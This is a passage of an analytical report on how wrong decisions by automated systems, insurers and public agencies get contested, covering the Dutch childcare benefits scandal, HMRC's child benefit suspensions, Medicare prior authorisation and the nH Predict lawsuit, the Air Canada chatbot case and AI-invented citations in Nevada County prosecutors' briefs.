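Dutch parents receive an allowance that covers part of their childcare costs. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk classification model that the tax authority used to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Officials examined the applications with high scores. The model was self-learning, meaning it could change how it worked without a programmer specifying each change.

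A parent could therefore come under suspicion because AI had misclassified them, but the tax authority's policy made the consequences severe. From 2012, it treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own contribution, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). Dual nationality was also a ground for suspicion. Parents lost the allowance without being told why.

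Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The allowance covers €10,000 and the parents owe the other €2,000, but they pay only €1,500. A proportionate response might be to recover a few hundred euros, but the tax authority would have demanded the whole €10,000. It would have done so however it had found the €500 shortfall, so it is hard to establish how much of the total harm the model caused.

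Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whom the authority ordered to repay all their childcare support at €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. When they fell behind, the fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000. The authorities took their two daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from families affected by the scandal, though this figure does not show how many would have stayed at home without the debts.

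Claimants in Michigan usually won if they got a hearing, but Dutch parents could notice a repayment demand, contest it and still lose, because the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the strict repayment rule until October 2019. Better letters or legal help would have achieved little while judges applied that rule. A parliamentary committee concluded that judges, ministers, officials and parliament itself had all played a part in the wrong done to parents, who had been powerless to fight back, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020).

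The scandal became public in 2018, at least six years after the strict policy began. A lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and journalists at RTL Nieuws and Trouw did much to expose it. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a later inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, examined the government's wider fraud policy, including its discriminatory risk profiles.

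The number of victims is disputed. The tax authority wrongly labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters, but the number who received compensation doesn't reliably show how many. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) reports that the newspaper NRC found the finance ministry had paid at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. NRC relied on seven sources close to the process and on internal documents. At €30,000 or more each, those payments would total at least €600 million.

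### Britain's child benefit suspensions

In August 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began using travel records to find people who had moved abroad but were still claiming child benefit. The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the system AI-driven. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes a simpler process in which the Home Office matched claimants against airline data and flagged those who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks. HMRC said its staff, not software, then decided whether to suspend or end payments.

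The records showed who had planned to fly, including people who cancelled. One family came under suspicion after a child had a seizure just before departure, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The data also left out ferries, trains and the land border with Ireland, so someone who flew out of Belfast, returned through Dublin and drove home could appear never to have come back.

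HMRC knew the data had gaps. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll tax records for signs that a person was still working in the UK, which removed 13% of the matches. Of the 3,656 people whose payments HMRC then suspended, 39% were eligible. For the full rollout, HMRC used temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office also searched five years of travel records instead of one, which HMRC noticed only later.

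HMRC stopped the payments before asking for evidence. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page form with 73 questions. Claimants had a month to send documents such as travel tickets, bank statements, a school letter and a medical summary. HMRC already held the tax records that would have cleared many of these claimants.

By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed that 8,829 of the 23,794 people were eligible and had cleared another 5,327 through the payroll check. These two groups made up 59% of the suspensions. HMRC had found 9,010 people ineligible, and the remaining cases were still open.

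These errors were discovered much sooner than those in the other schemes. HMRC received a surge of calls in October, and members of parliament and journalists took up the complaints. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reported on families in Northern Ireland. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, restored the payroll check and let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone. It had resolved 76% of the eligible claimants' cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December.

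Even then, HMRC's usual measures did not show the problem. Total complaints about child benefit did not rise, although thousands of eligible people had lost their payments.

The payroll check accounted for 38% of the corrections, and it protected people whether or not they had completed the form. But it could not clear people who do not appear in payroll records, including many self-employed people. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so its count of ineligible claimants may include eligible people who missed the letter or could not face the questions. The National Audit Office does not give the number of non-responders. HMRC may also have counted some ineligible people as eligible, because confirming eligibility by phone required less evidence.

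When HMRC resumed the scheme in March 2026, it put the payroll check back at the start and gave people at least a month to reply before suspending payments, but someone who never replies can still lose the benefit.

### What brought the errors to light

| Programme | Tool | Scale of known errors | Time before it stopped or changed | Who forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | Fixed rules | 43,928 uncontested fraud findings reversed | 22 months | Claimants who sued |
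| Robodebt, Australia | Fixed rules | More than $750 million recovered from 381,000 people | About 4 years | A test case, after years of criticism |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Self-learning risk model and a strict repayment policy | Thousands of parents, exact number disputed | At least 6 years | Parents and their lawyer, journalists and members of parliament |
| Child benefit, UK | Data matching, with decisions by staff | 14,156 eligible people suspended | About 3 months | Claimants' calls, members of parliament and journalists |

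The ordinary appeals process did not bring about the change in any of the four cases. The British errors were probably easier to expose because HMRC stopped regular payments to thousands of people within a few weeks, and those people noticed at about the same time. A Michigan claimant might discover a debt a year after the decision, when a tax refund failed to arrive, and not know that others were in the same position.

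Four cases are too few to show how often appeals fail, and these four are known because they became scandals. An agency would attract little attention if its appeals process exposed a fault within the first month, or if nobody ever discovered its errors.

### Errors in systems that people run

Replacing software with officials would not have prevented all these mistakes. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan stopped automating fraud decisions, judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41% of all the cases they heard. Some of those decisions may predate the change, and a reversal rate is not an error rate, but this rate suggests that human decisions were often questionable.

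In New Zealand, thousands of pensioners, veterans and other beneficiaries wrongly lost a winter energy payment in 2026 because of a gap in a new law on eligibility reviews, according to News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026). A Ministry of Social Development employee questioned the suspensions on 30 April, two days after the season's payments began. Senior leaders did not learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August.

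News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026) reports that the ministry also wrongly suspended other benefits because staff could not keep up with the paperwork. The prime minister and the social development minister had assured Parliament that this had not happened. The Otago Daily Times gives the cost in its headline, *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*. The government had planned to automate parts of the reviews, but News Wire, which describes itself as AI-powered, attributes the two failures to how the law was drafted and to the paperwork backlog.

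Agencies also make mistakes in claimants' favour, which is one reason they want automated checks. Michigan paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, including claims from people in prison, according to WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). In Britain, HMRC estimates that the first rollout of its travel-data checks saved £60 million. Abandoning such checks would protect eligible people from wrongful suspensions, but the agency would also keep paying people who had left the country.

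Automation could also find people who receive too little. An agency with weekly payroll data could look for claimants who overstated their earnings as easily as for those who understated them. HMRC came close to this when it searched payroll records for evidence in claimants' favour and restored 5,327 payments. Robodebt, by contrast, looked for overpayments. Whether matching records helps or harms claimants depends largely on which errors the agency looks for and how much proof it requires before acting.

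### Auditing the decisions nobody contests

The most useful evidence would come from random audits of uncontested decisions. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions to cut or refuse benefits, and people contest 500 of them and win 200. The reversal rate is 40%, but it doesn't show how many of the other 9,500 decisions were wrong. If independent reviewers checked a random 400 of those and found 40 wrong, the agency could estimate that about 950 uncontested decisions were wrong. Appeals would then have corrected 200 of about 1,150 errors, or 17%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true share would probably lie between 14% and 23%.

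The reviewers would need to separate decisions that were wrong from decisions that the evidence did not support. Michigan's review grouped together people who owed nothing, people who had made an honest mistake and people who had never answered. An audit with separate categories would show how many people had lost money they were entitled to keep. It should apply the same standards to contested decisions so that they can be compared with uncontested ones.

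HMRC could start by taking a random sample of the people who never replied and looking for their children in school and health records. If almost all the families had left the country, ending payments to people who don't reply would be a fairly accurate policy. If many were still in the UK, the count of 9,010 ineligible claimants would be too high, and the estimated savings would include money that HMRC owed to families.

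Agencies could also test why people do not appeal. They could send a random half of claimants the standard letter and the other half a letter that explains the evidence against them in plain terms, with an appeal form enclosed. If more people in the second group appealed and they won about as often as those in the first, the standard letter had been deterring people with good cases from appealing. If the extra appeals mostly failed, many of the people who did not appeal had probably been right not to.

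A benefits agency could also compare software with officials in a randomised trial, like the one the Home Office could run on its asylum summaries. The auditors should look for underpayments as well as overpayments, and record how long each correction took.

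## Do patients and customers contest wrong decisions by firms?

US health insurers have to report how many requests they deny, how many denials people appeal and how many appeals succeed. Few benefits agencies publish comparable counts. The insurers' figures don't separate decisions that involved AI from those that didn't, but they show how rarely patients appeal a denial.

An insurer can refuse to pay before or after treatment. Under prior authorisation, a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient, so a wrong refusal can leave the patient untreated. A claim denied after treatment may leave the patient with a bill.

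### How often people appeal

About half of the people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, have chosen a private version called Medicare Advantage. The American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026) summarises an analysis of these plans' records by KFF, a health policy research organisation. In 2024, the plans denied 4.1 million requests to approve care in advance, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials and won 80.7% of the appeals.

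KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* has newer figures, for 2025. According to MedCity News (2026), they cover 14 insurers with about 71 million members. They include Medicaid plans and plans from the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, where people buy their own insurance. The reversal rates for 2025 come from Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*, which describes appeals as rare. For marketplace claims in 2024, the denial rate comes from Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024*, and the appeal figures come from KFF data that Likelier quotes.

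| | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage requests, 2025 | 12% | Rare | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care requests, 2025 | 14% | Rare | 47% |
| Marketplace requests, 2025 | 18% | Rare | 43% |
| Marketplace in-network claims, 2024 | 19% | About 0.3% | 34% |

The Medicare Advantage figures for the two years come from different groups of insurers, so they do not show that the plans became stricter or that appeals became harder to win.

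Marketplace customers appealed fewer than 263,000 of about 85 million denied claims. They may have had no reason to appeal many of the others. A clinic may have sent the same bill twice, for example, or left out a code and then sent a corrected claim. In its original analysis of 2023 claims, which it later revised, KFF found that 6% of denials involved medical necessity and 18% were for administrative reasons.

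KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* shows that the share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024. AI tools that draft patients' appeals could raise it further.

### What successful appeals say about other denials

As with property tax appeals, the high reversal rate is weak evidence of how many of the denials that nobody appealed were wrong. People who appeal may have unusually strong cases, but the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, and their cases may be just as strong.

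Out of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, patients appealed 115 and won about 93. For simplicity, we can treat every reversed denial as wrong and every upheld one as right. Insurers then made about 93 errors if all 885 unappealed denials were right, and about 978 if they were all wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 9% to 98%.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials per 1,000 | Share of wrong denials that appeals corrected |
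|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93 | 100% |
| 10% | 181 | 51% |
| 40% | 447 | 21% |
| 80% | 801 | 12% |
| 100% | 978 | 9% |

For marketplace claims the range is even wider, from 0.1% to 99.8%, because so few people appeal.

The simplifying assumption that overturned denials were wrong and upheld denials were right is also doubtful. An insurer may refuse a request because the doctor forgot to attach a scan, then approve it on appeal once the scan arrives. The refusal was reasonable given what was in the file, but the patient needed the treatment all along. Insurers also uphold some wrong denials.

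A random audit gives a better estimate of how often insurers wrongly deny care. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department published a review of 250 prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019, sampled from 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage companies. About 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is much lower than the reversal rate, but it still means insurers wrongly refused care to many people.

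Patients appealed only 7.5% of denials that year. Even if every appeal had corrected one of these errors, more than 40% of the errors would have remained. This estimate is rough because the sample was small, and it predates most of the disputes over AI.

### How a prediction can end cover for nursing care

After a hospital stay, an older patient may need several weeks of nursing and physiotherapy in a nursing home. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, has used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long such care should last. The tool came from naviHealth, a company UnitedHealth bought. It predicts the number of days by comparing the patient with about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) by Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry.

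Suppose an 85-year-old woman moves to a nursing home after breaking her hip, and the tool predicts a stay of 17 days. A care coordinator plans her discharge for day 17, and a doctor working for the insurer then agrees to end her cover. Under Medicare's rules, she gets at least two days' notice and can request a fast appeal until noon on the day before her cover ends. If she misses that deadline or loses the appeal, she may have to pay for more care herself or go home before she can safely climb the stairs.

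A prediction can be right on average and wrong for many individuals. If half of all similar patients need more than 17 days of care, ending everyone's cover on day 17 ends it too early for half of them. A patient's doctors may know that she lives alone or that her wound has become infected, which the prediction may not reflect.

Potter reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 17-day prediction, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, coordinators could still give one person an extra week if others left earlier than predicted. If it applied to each patient, they had almost no room to disagree with the tool.

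### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that it did not cover his care after the denial and that someone appealed on his behalf, but denies that it acted wrongfully.

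The company also admits the main dates in the case of another patient, William Hull, who went into hospital after a cardiac arrest. It received a request for skilled nursing care on 19 July 2023 and refused it on 24 July. Hull was back in hospital on 28 July. The dates show how little time a patient may have to contest a refusal, though they do not prove that this one was wrong or caused his return.

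Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that owns naviHealth, responds that nH Predict supports care planning and that qualified physicians decide whether care is medically necessary, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary of the case, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

| Issue | Families' allegation | UnitedHealth's response | Position of the court by September 2026 |
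|---|---|---|---|
| Role of nH Predict | It replaced doctors' judgement | Physicians make the decisions | No ruling |
| Accuracy | It has a 90% error rate | Denies it | No ruling |
| Insurance contract | UnitedHealth broke a promise that clinical staff would decide | Denies it | The claim can proceed |
| Other patients | The families can sue on behalf of a wider class | A class action would be inappropriate | No class certified |

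Like the reversal rate for the whole industry, the alleged 90% error rate is flawed because it covers only denials that patients appealed. Potter explains that the families based it on the share of appealed denials that UnitedHealth reversed, while alleging that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 on appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

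Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the original claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth then asked the court to look first at whether it had used nH Predict instead of physicians in the families' own cases. The court refused in September 2025, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025).

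The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) gave the families much more access to UnitedHealth's records. ArentFox Schiff report that the company must hand over documents about the tool, the savings expected from it, and staff pay and performance reviews, some dating back to 2017. It must also identify the medical directors and coordinators who helped deny cover to 300 potential class members. A patient appealing alone would be very unlikely to obtain such records. The records will not become public, so they won't directly help patients outside the case.

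The most recent ruling concerned damages. UnitedHealth wanted to argue that the filed-rate doctrine limits what the families can claim. This doctrine stops courts from in effect changing prices that a regulator has approved. The families objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company had missed the deadline for new defences by over a year. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins let the company add the defence on 1 September. The ruling did not decide whether the defence was valid.

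UnitedHealth also argues that the court should reject claims from patients who did not complete the appeals process before suing. If the court agrees, patients who gave up early could lose the chance to benefit from a lawsuit brought by those who completed it.

Even if the families win, the case might not show how often nH Predict was wrong. The contract claims depend on whether clinicians made the decisions, as UnitedHealth promised in its policies. A court could find that UnitedHealth broke that promise without deciding which patients needed more care.

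### Cigna's bulk reviews

Cigna, another large insurer, used a system called PxDx to review claims after treatment. The software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for the test or procedure. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the software sent the claim to a company doctor, who could deny a whole batch at once without opening the patients' files.

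The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. It also described a document in which the company estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

Cigna said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI, and that it could not deny anyone care because the treatment had already taken place. PxDx does appear to be rule-based automation. But patients could still be billed for the treatment. Although a doctor formally made each decision, the review could have caught very few errors, because a doctor who spent a second on a claim could not have discovered that an unusual symptom justified the test.

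Patients have sued Cigna over PxDx, and Georgetown Law lists the case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, as pending. It also lists *Barrows v. Humana*, a lawsuit against another insurer that used nH Predict.

### From the Senate investigation to WISeR

In October 2024, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company had started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing supports the families' account, but nH Predict was only one part of a new way of managing this care, and a higher denial rate does not show how many denials were wrong.

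Since March 2026, federal rules have required many insurers to publish their approval and denial rates, though not for each type of service. Some states, including California, have also passed laws requiring a clinician to make these decisions. Meanwhile, the federal government has introduced AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, where doctors had rarely needed approval in advance.

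The programme, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to treatment from 15 January 2026, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The services include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and knee surgery for arthritis. Some of these treatments do little for many of the patients who receive them, so refusing a request can protect a patient as well as save money.

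Private companies review the requests, using AI if they choose. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes two safeguards: a human clinician must review every denial, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. But the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, so they profit from wrong denials that nobody overturns.

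In 2022, before WISeR, patients appealed 6.4% of prior authorisation denials in traditional Medicare. If they appealed the same share of a company's wrong denials and won 80% of those appeals, the company would keep its payment for about 95% of the wrong denials. Doctors can also resubmit a request with more evidence, which would reduce the company's gain. Poor scores for accuracy and timeliness also lower the companies' payments, but only by 5% to 10%, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing the agency.

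According to the records, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved. *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (National Law Review, 2026) reports an initial approval rate of 62% in early data from Texas. Medicare chose these services because it suspected waste, so a high refusal rate could be a success or a failure. Nobody has published an independent check of which refusals were right.

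Some patients and doctors did not get the information they needed to appeal. Hanson reports that on 27 February the agency told Zyter, the company covering Arizona, that no decision letters had gone out to doctors or patients. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a letter, some for 23 days. Doctors in Washington complained of blank or incomplete letters. Zyter blamed technical problems and said that by the end of February it was meeting the programme's deadlines.

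The companies' algorithms are even harder to check. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that the agency and one of the companies, Humata, declined to disclose the logic behind Humata's system. A doctor can still argue that a patient needs an injection without knowing how the software works, but outsiders cannot tell whether the system keeps making the same mistake.

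Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study that compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients received steroid injections for back pain 15% less often than expected, and other targeted services nearly 20% less often. The gap narrowed after the first three months. The researchers could not tell whether the care patients missed was wasteful or necessary.

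Some of the drop may come from doctors who stopped requesting these treatments. Their patients would have no denial to appeal, so they would not appear in any reversal rate.

*Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a proposal to end the programme, largely because of Republican opposition. Hanson notes that the law funding the government expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to stop the programme.

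### A customer who proved a chatbot wrong

Some errors are much easier to prove, as in the 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after his grandmother died in November 2022. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. He did so, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow the discount after travel.

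Moffatt had saved a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still would not refund the difference. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles small claims, and represented himself.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. The airline also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page, which the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal replied that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay a total of C$812.02, made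 up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and the tribunal's fees.

The screenshot showed what the chatbot had told him, and the airline's own public page contradicted it, so he did not need an expert, a lawyer or the company's internal records. The fees were C$125, and he could recover them if he won. He did not have to prove how the chatbot worked. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about this, so it is unclear from the case whether a language model invented the answer or the chatbot repeated a badly written script.

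A nursing-home patient is in a much weaker position. She may never see the number of days nH Predict gave her, and no public page states how long she needs to recover. Her case depends on a medical judgement, and she may have only a day or two to contest the decision while she is still ill.

Even so, it took Moffatt more than a year to recover a few hundred dollars. Many customers would have accepted the loss, or the C$200 voucher the airline offered him. The tribunal did not order Air Canada to look for other people who had received the same answer, and their number is unknown.

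### Checking the denials that nobody appeals

The inspector general could repeat the 2019 review with recent denials that nobody appealed, using separate random samples for nursing care and for WISeR. Independent doctors would judge each denial twice, first on the file the insurer had and then on the patient's full medical records. If most denials were reasonable on the original file but wrong on the full records, insurers and doctors would need a better way to exchange documents. If many were wrong even on the original file, the insurers' reviews would be failing.

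UnitedHealth's records could help show whether its physicians, rather than the nH Predict tool, decide when coverage ends. The most informative cases would be those in which a patient's own doctor asked for more days than the tool predicted. If coverage in these cases nearly always ended close to the predicted date, the company's physicians were probably deferring to the tool. If they often allowed the extra days, the company's account that they make the decisions would be more convincing. Independent reviewers would still have to judge whether the patients needed the extra days.

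A review of denials would miss people whose doctors stopped asking for treatment. Researchers could check whether WISeR harmed them by comparing pain, mobility and later hospital visits among patients in the six states with those of similar patients elsewhere. If patients in the six states did no worse despite receiving fewer injections, much of the treatment they missed was probably unnecessary.

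Checking a chatbot would be much cheaper. Each month, an airline could compare the answers in a random sample of saved conversations with its published policies. When it found a wrong answer, it could search for other customers who had received it and offer them refunds, whether or not they had complained.

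## Who finds invented citations in court, and who is punished?

An invented citation should be one of the easiest institutional errors to prove, because the other side receives the document and anyone with a legal database can look for the case. Yet when prosecutors in Nevada County, California, filed six briefs with false citations in 2025, they reported none of the errors before a judge or the defence found them.

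### The Nevada County briefs

In August 2025, Kyle Kjoller was in jail awaiting trial. Civil Rights Corps and the county's public defender filed a habeas corpus petition for him, which asks a court to release someone held unlawfully. On 4 September a deputy district attorney, Madison Maxwell, filed an answer urging California's Third District Court of Appeal to leave him in jail. She declared under penalty of perjury that its contents were true. Three of the cases cited in the answer did not exist, according to a filing by Kjoller's lawyers, *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order* (Santina, White and colleagues, 2026). That is one side's account, but the district attorney's office has since admitted that its briefs cited non-existent cases.

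A citation to a US case gives the names of the parties, a volume of law reports and a page number. The names in Maxwell's answer matched no case, but the volumes and pages led to real cases on other subjects. One was about whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon, and another was about a man who worked for a scooter company. When Kjoller's lawyers complained, Maxwell replied that the citations "belong to real cases", which was true only of the volume and page numbers. Law reports consist almost entirely of cases, so an invented volume and page number will often lead to a real case.

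Santina and colleagues list six briefs with false citations, filed in four criminal cases. Two of the defendants, Taylor McGrath and Alvin Mosley, had applied for mental health diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of being prosecuted. Kalen Turner was trying to keep evidence out of a drugs case.

| Brief | Who found the errors | Days from filing until someone found them | Days from filing until the office withdrew or fully corrected the brief |
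|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | Judge | 20 | 20 |
| McGrath | Defence | 78 | 145 |
| Kjoller | Defence | 13 | 176 |
| Mosley | Defence | 62 | 126 |
| McGrath, amended | Defence | Errors left over from the first version | 53 |
| Mosley, amended | Defence | Errors left over from the first version | 63 |

The judge in Turner's case raised the problem on 28 August with Lydia Stuart, the office's second-in-command, and warned her about AI hallucinations. Stuart later declared that the office had immediately told its prosecutors not to rely on AI and had ordered them to check their past filings. Maxwell filed the Kjoller answer a week after the judge's warning and the Mosley brief a week after that. The McGrath brief, which she had filed two weeks before the warning, stayed in the court's file until the defence found the errors at the end of October.

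The table shows that an order to check old briefs led to no corrections before someone outside the office complained. Nobody knows how many false citations the office's prosecutors removed before filing, so the table can't show how good the office's own checks were.

Correcting the briefs also took more than one attempt. In November, Maxwell filed new versions of the McGrath and Mosley briefs. She removed invented quotations and replaced a false citation with a real one, but she still cited real cases for points they did not address. One brief cited a case for a standard of proof that the case never mentions. Stuart told the trial court that the office had corrected the errors, and the district attorney, Jesse Wilson, wrote in a local newspaper that it had done so promptly.

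### What the prosecutors said about AI

The Nevada County District Attorney's Office admitted early on that a prosecutor had used AI in one brief. In a public statement, it said it had withdrawn the brief immediately, before the court took up the legal issue. In November 2025 Wilson told a newspaper that AI had caused the errors in Turner's case but not those in Kjoller's or McGrath's.

Maxwell gave several explanations for the errors in her own briefs. She told one of Kjoller's lawyers that she had mixed up cases she had open in different browser tabs. At a hearing in McGrath's case, she said she had typed a non-existent case name herself and put quotation marks around words she meant to italicise. She also said she had copied one false citation from another brief without checking it. By March 2026 the office had not identified that brief, so there may be a seventh brief with a false citation.

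Santina and colleagues also report that Stuart asked the acting public defender, Thomas Angell, to withdraw the request for sanctions and suggested that it was unethical to allege AI use without a good basis. After the appeal court refused the request, she emailed the defence a list of rules they might have broken. Stuart says she was only noting the general principle that an unfounded motion for sanctions can itself lead to sanctions. Kjoller's lawyers took the email as a threat and carried on. A defendant without a lawyer might well have dropped the matter after receiving that email, even with proof that the cited cases did not exist.

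In February 2026, after the state's highest court intervened, the office changed its position and admitted that four cases contained errors that looked like AI hallucinations. Government Technology's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors* quotes the office's response, which said it had not been fully prepared for the risks of generative AI. The office had since trained its staff, adopted an AI policy, started using an AI tool from a legal research company, and taken one prosecutor off all casework.

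In August, after she had left for another county's district attorney's office, Maxwell gave her own account in a sworn declaration, described in Johnson (2026), *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*, a report for the news site CalMatters. She said that Stuart had urged prosecutors to use AI without any policy or training on how to do so, and that her supervisor had refused to let her report the mistakes and apologise straight away. The office did not immediately respond to CalMatters' questions about this.

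Maxwell had joined the office in 2024, in her first job after law school. She said she had used generative AI to edit documents and had not known that it could insert cases that don't exist. Her account is much better evidence of AI use than the form of the citations alone. The cause of each error is still uncertain, because she said she could not tell which errors came from AI, her own drafting or the effects of an illness.

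### From the first refusal to a referee

The Third District Court of Appeal agreed with Kjoller that his detention was unlawful and ordered a new bail hearing, so the invented cases did not decide his petition. (He was later convicted of illegal possession of firearms, but that has no bearing on whether the county could lawfully hold him before trial.) But the court twice refused to impose sanctions, ABA Journal reported. Angell had asked for $23,000 in legal fees for the time spent uncovering the errors.

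Civil Rights Corps asked the California Supreme Court to review the refusal on 30 October 2025. By then its lawyers had found false citations in other cases from the same prosecutors' office, so they could present the Kjoller brief as part of a pattern. In January 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back and told the appeal court to issue an order to show cause, which required the prosecutors' office to explain why it should not face sanctions. The appeal court had turned down the request without asking prosecutors to justify themselves, according to Horvitz & Levy, a law firm that follows the Supreme Court.

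In its answer, the office argued that sanctions would serve no purpose because it had already dealt with the problem. It had reviewed 18 months of its own briefs and found only "minor or non-substantive" citation problems, none of which it attributed to AI. It dated the serious errors to about four weeks in August and September 2025, a period that excludes the faulty amended briefs of November.

Santina and colleagues replied that the office had not disclosed how many briefs it reviewed, who reviewed them, or how it could tell that AI was not responsible. It had also not told the defence which cases were affected. The office may be right that these errors were minor, but it had earlier described the errors in the McGrath brief as mere "citation inaccuracies".

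They asked for a referee, a person appointed by an appeal court to take evidence and establish facts. Their draft order would make Wilson, Stuart, Maxwell and the prosecutor in Turner's case answer questions under oath. The office would also have to hand over its AI policy, the records of its internal review and earlier drafts of the six briefs. In August 2026, a few days after Maxwell's declaration became public, the appeal court said it would appoint a referee. The defence had identified the false citations about eleven months before the court agreed to this independent inquiry.

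### What it took to find the errors

Kjoller's lawyers found the false citations by checking them by hand. The McGrath brief cited 12 cases and constitutional provisions. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take two hours. A defence office that received 300 such briefs a year would need 600 hours, or about a third of one lawyer's working time, and would spend most of it checking citations that were real.

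Few public defenders could spare the resources to check prosecutors' citations. Kjoller's lawyers told the state Supreme Court, in a petition quoted in the Daily Journal, that the public defender's budget was less than half the district attorney's, although the office handles most of the county's criminal cases. They added that the judges were too busy to check every case in every prosecution filing. Judges do sometimes check, as the Turner hearing shows, but the same court had the McGrath brief for 78 days before the defence pointed out its errors.

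The times in the table probably reflect where Civil Rights Corps was working. Its lawyers were already on Kjoller's case and found the errors there in 13 days. They discovered the other briefs only after they had reason to distrust the office. Without Kjoller's petition, the courts might have relied on cases that prosecutors had misdescribed when deciding whether McGrath and Mosley could have treatment. A similar brief from an office that nobody suspected would probably have gone unnoticed.

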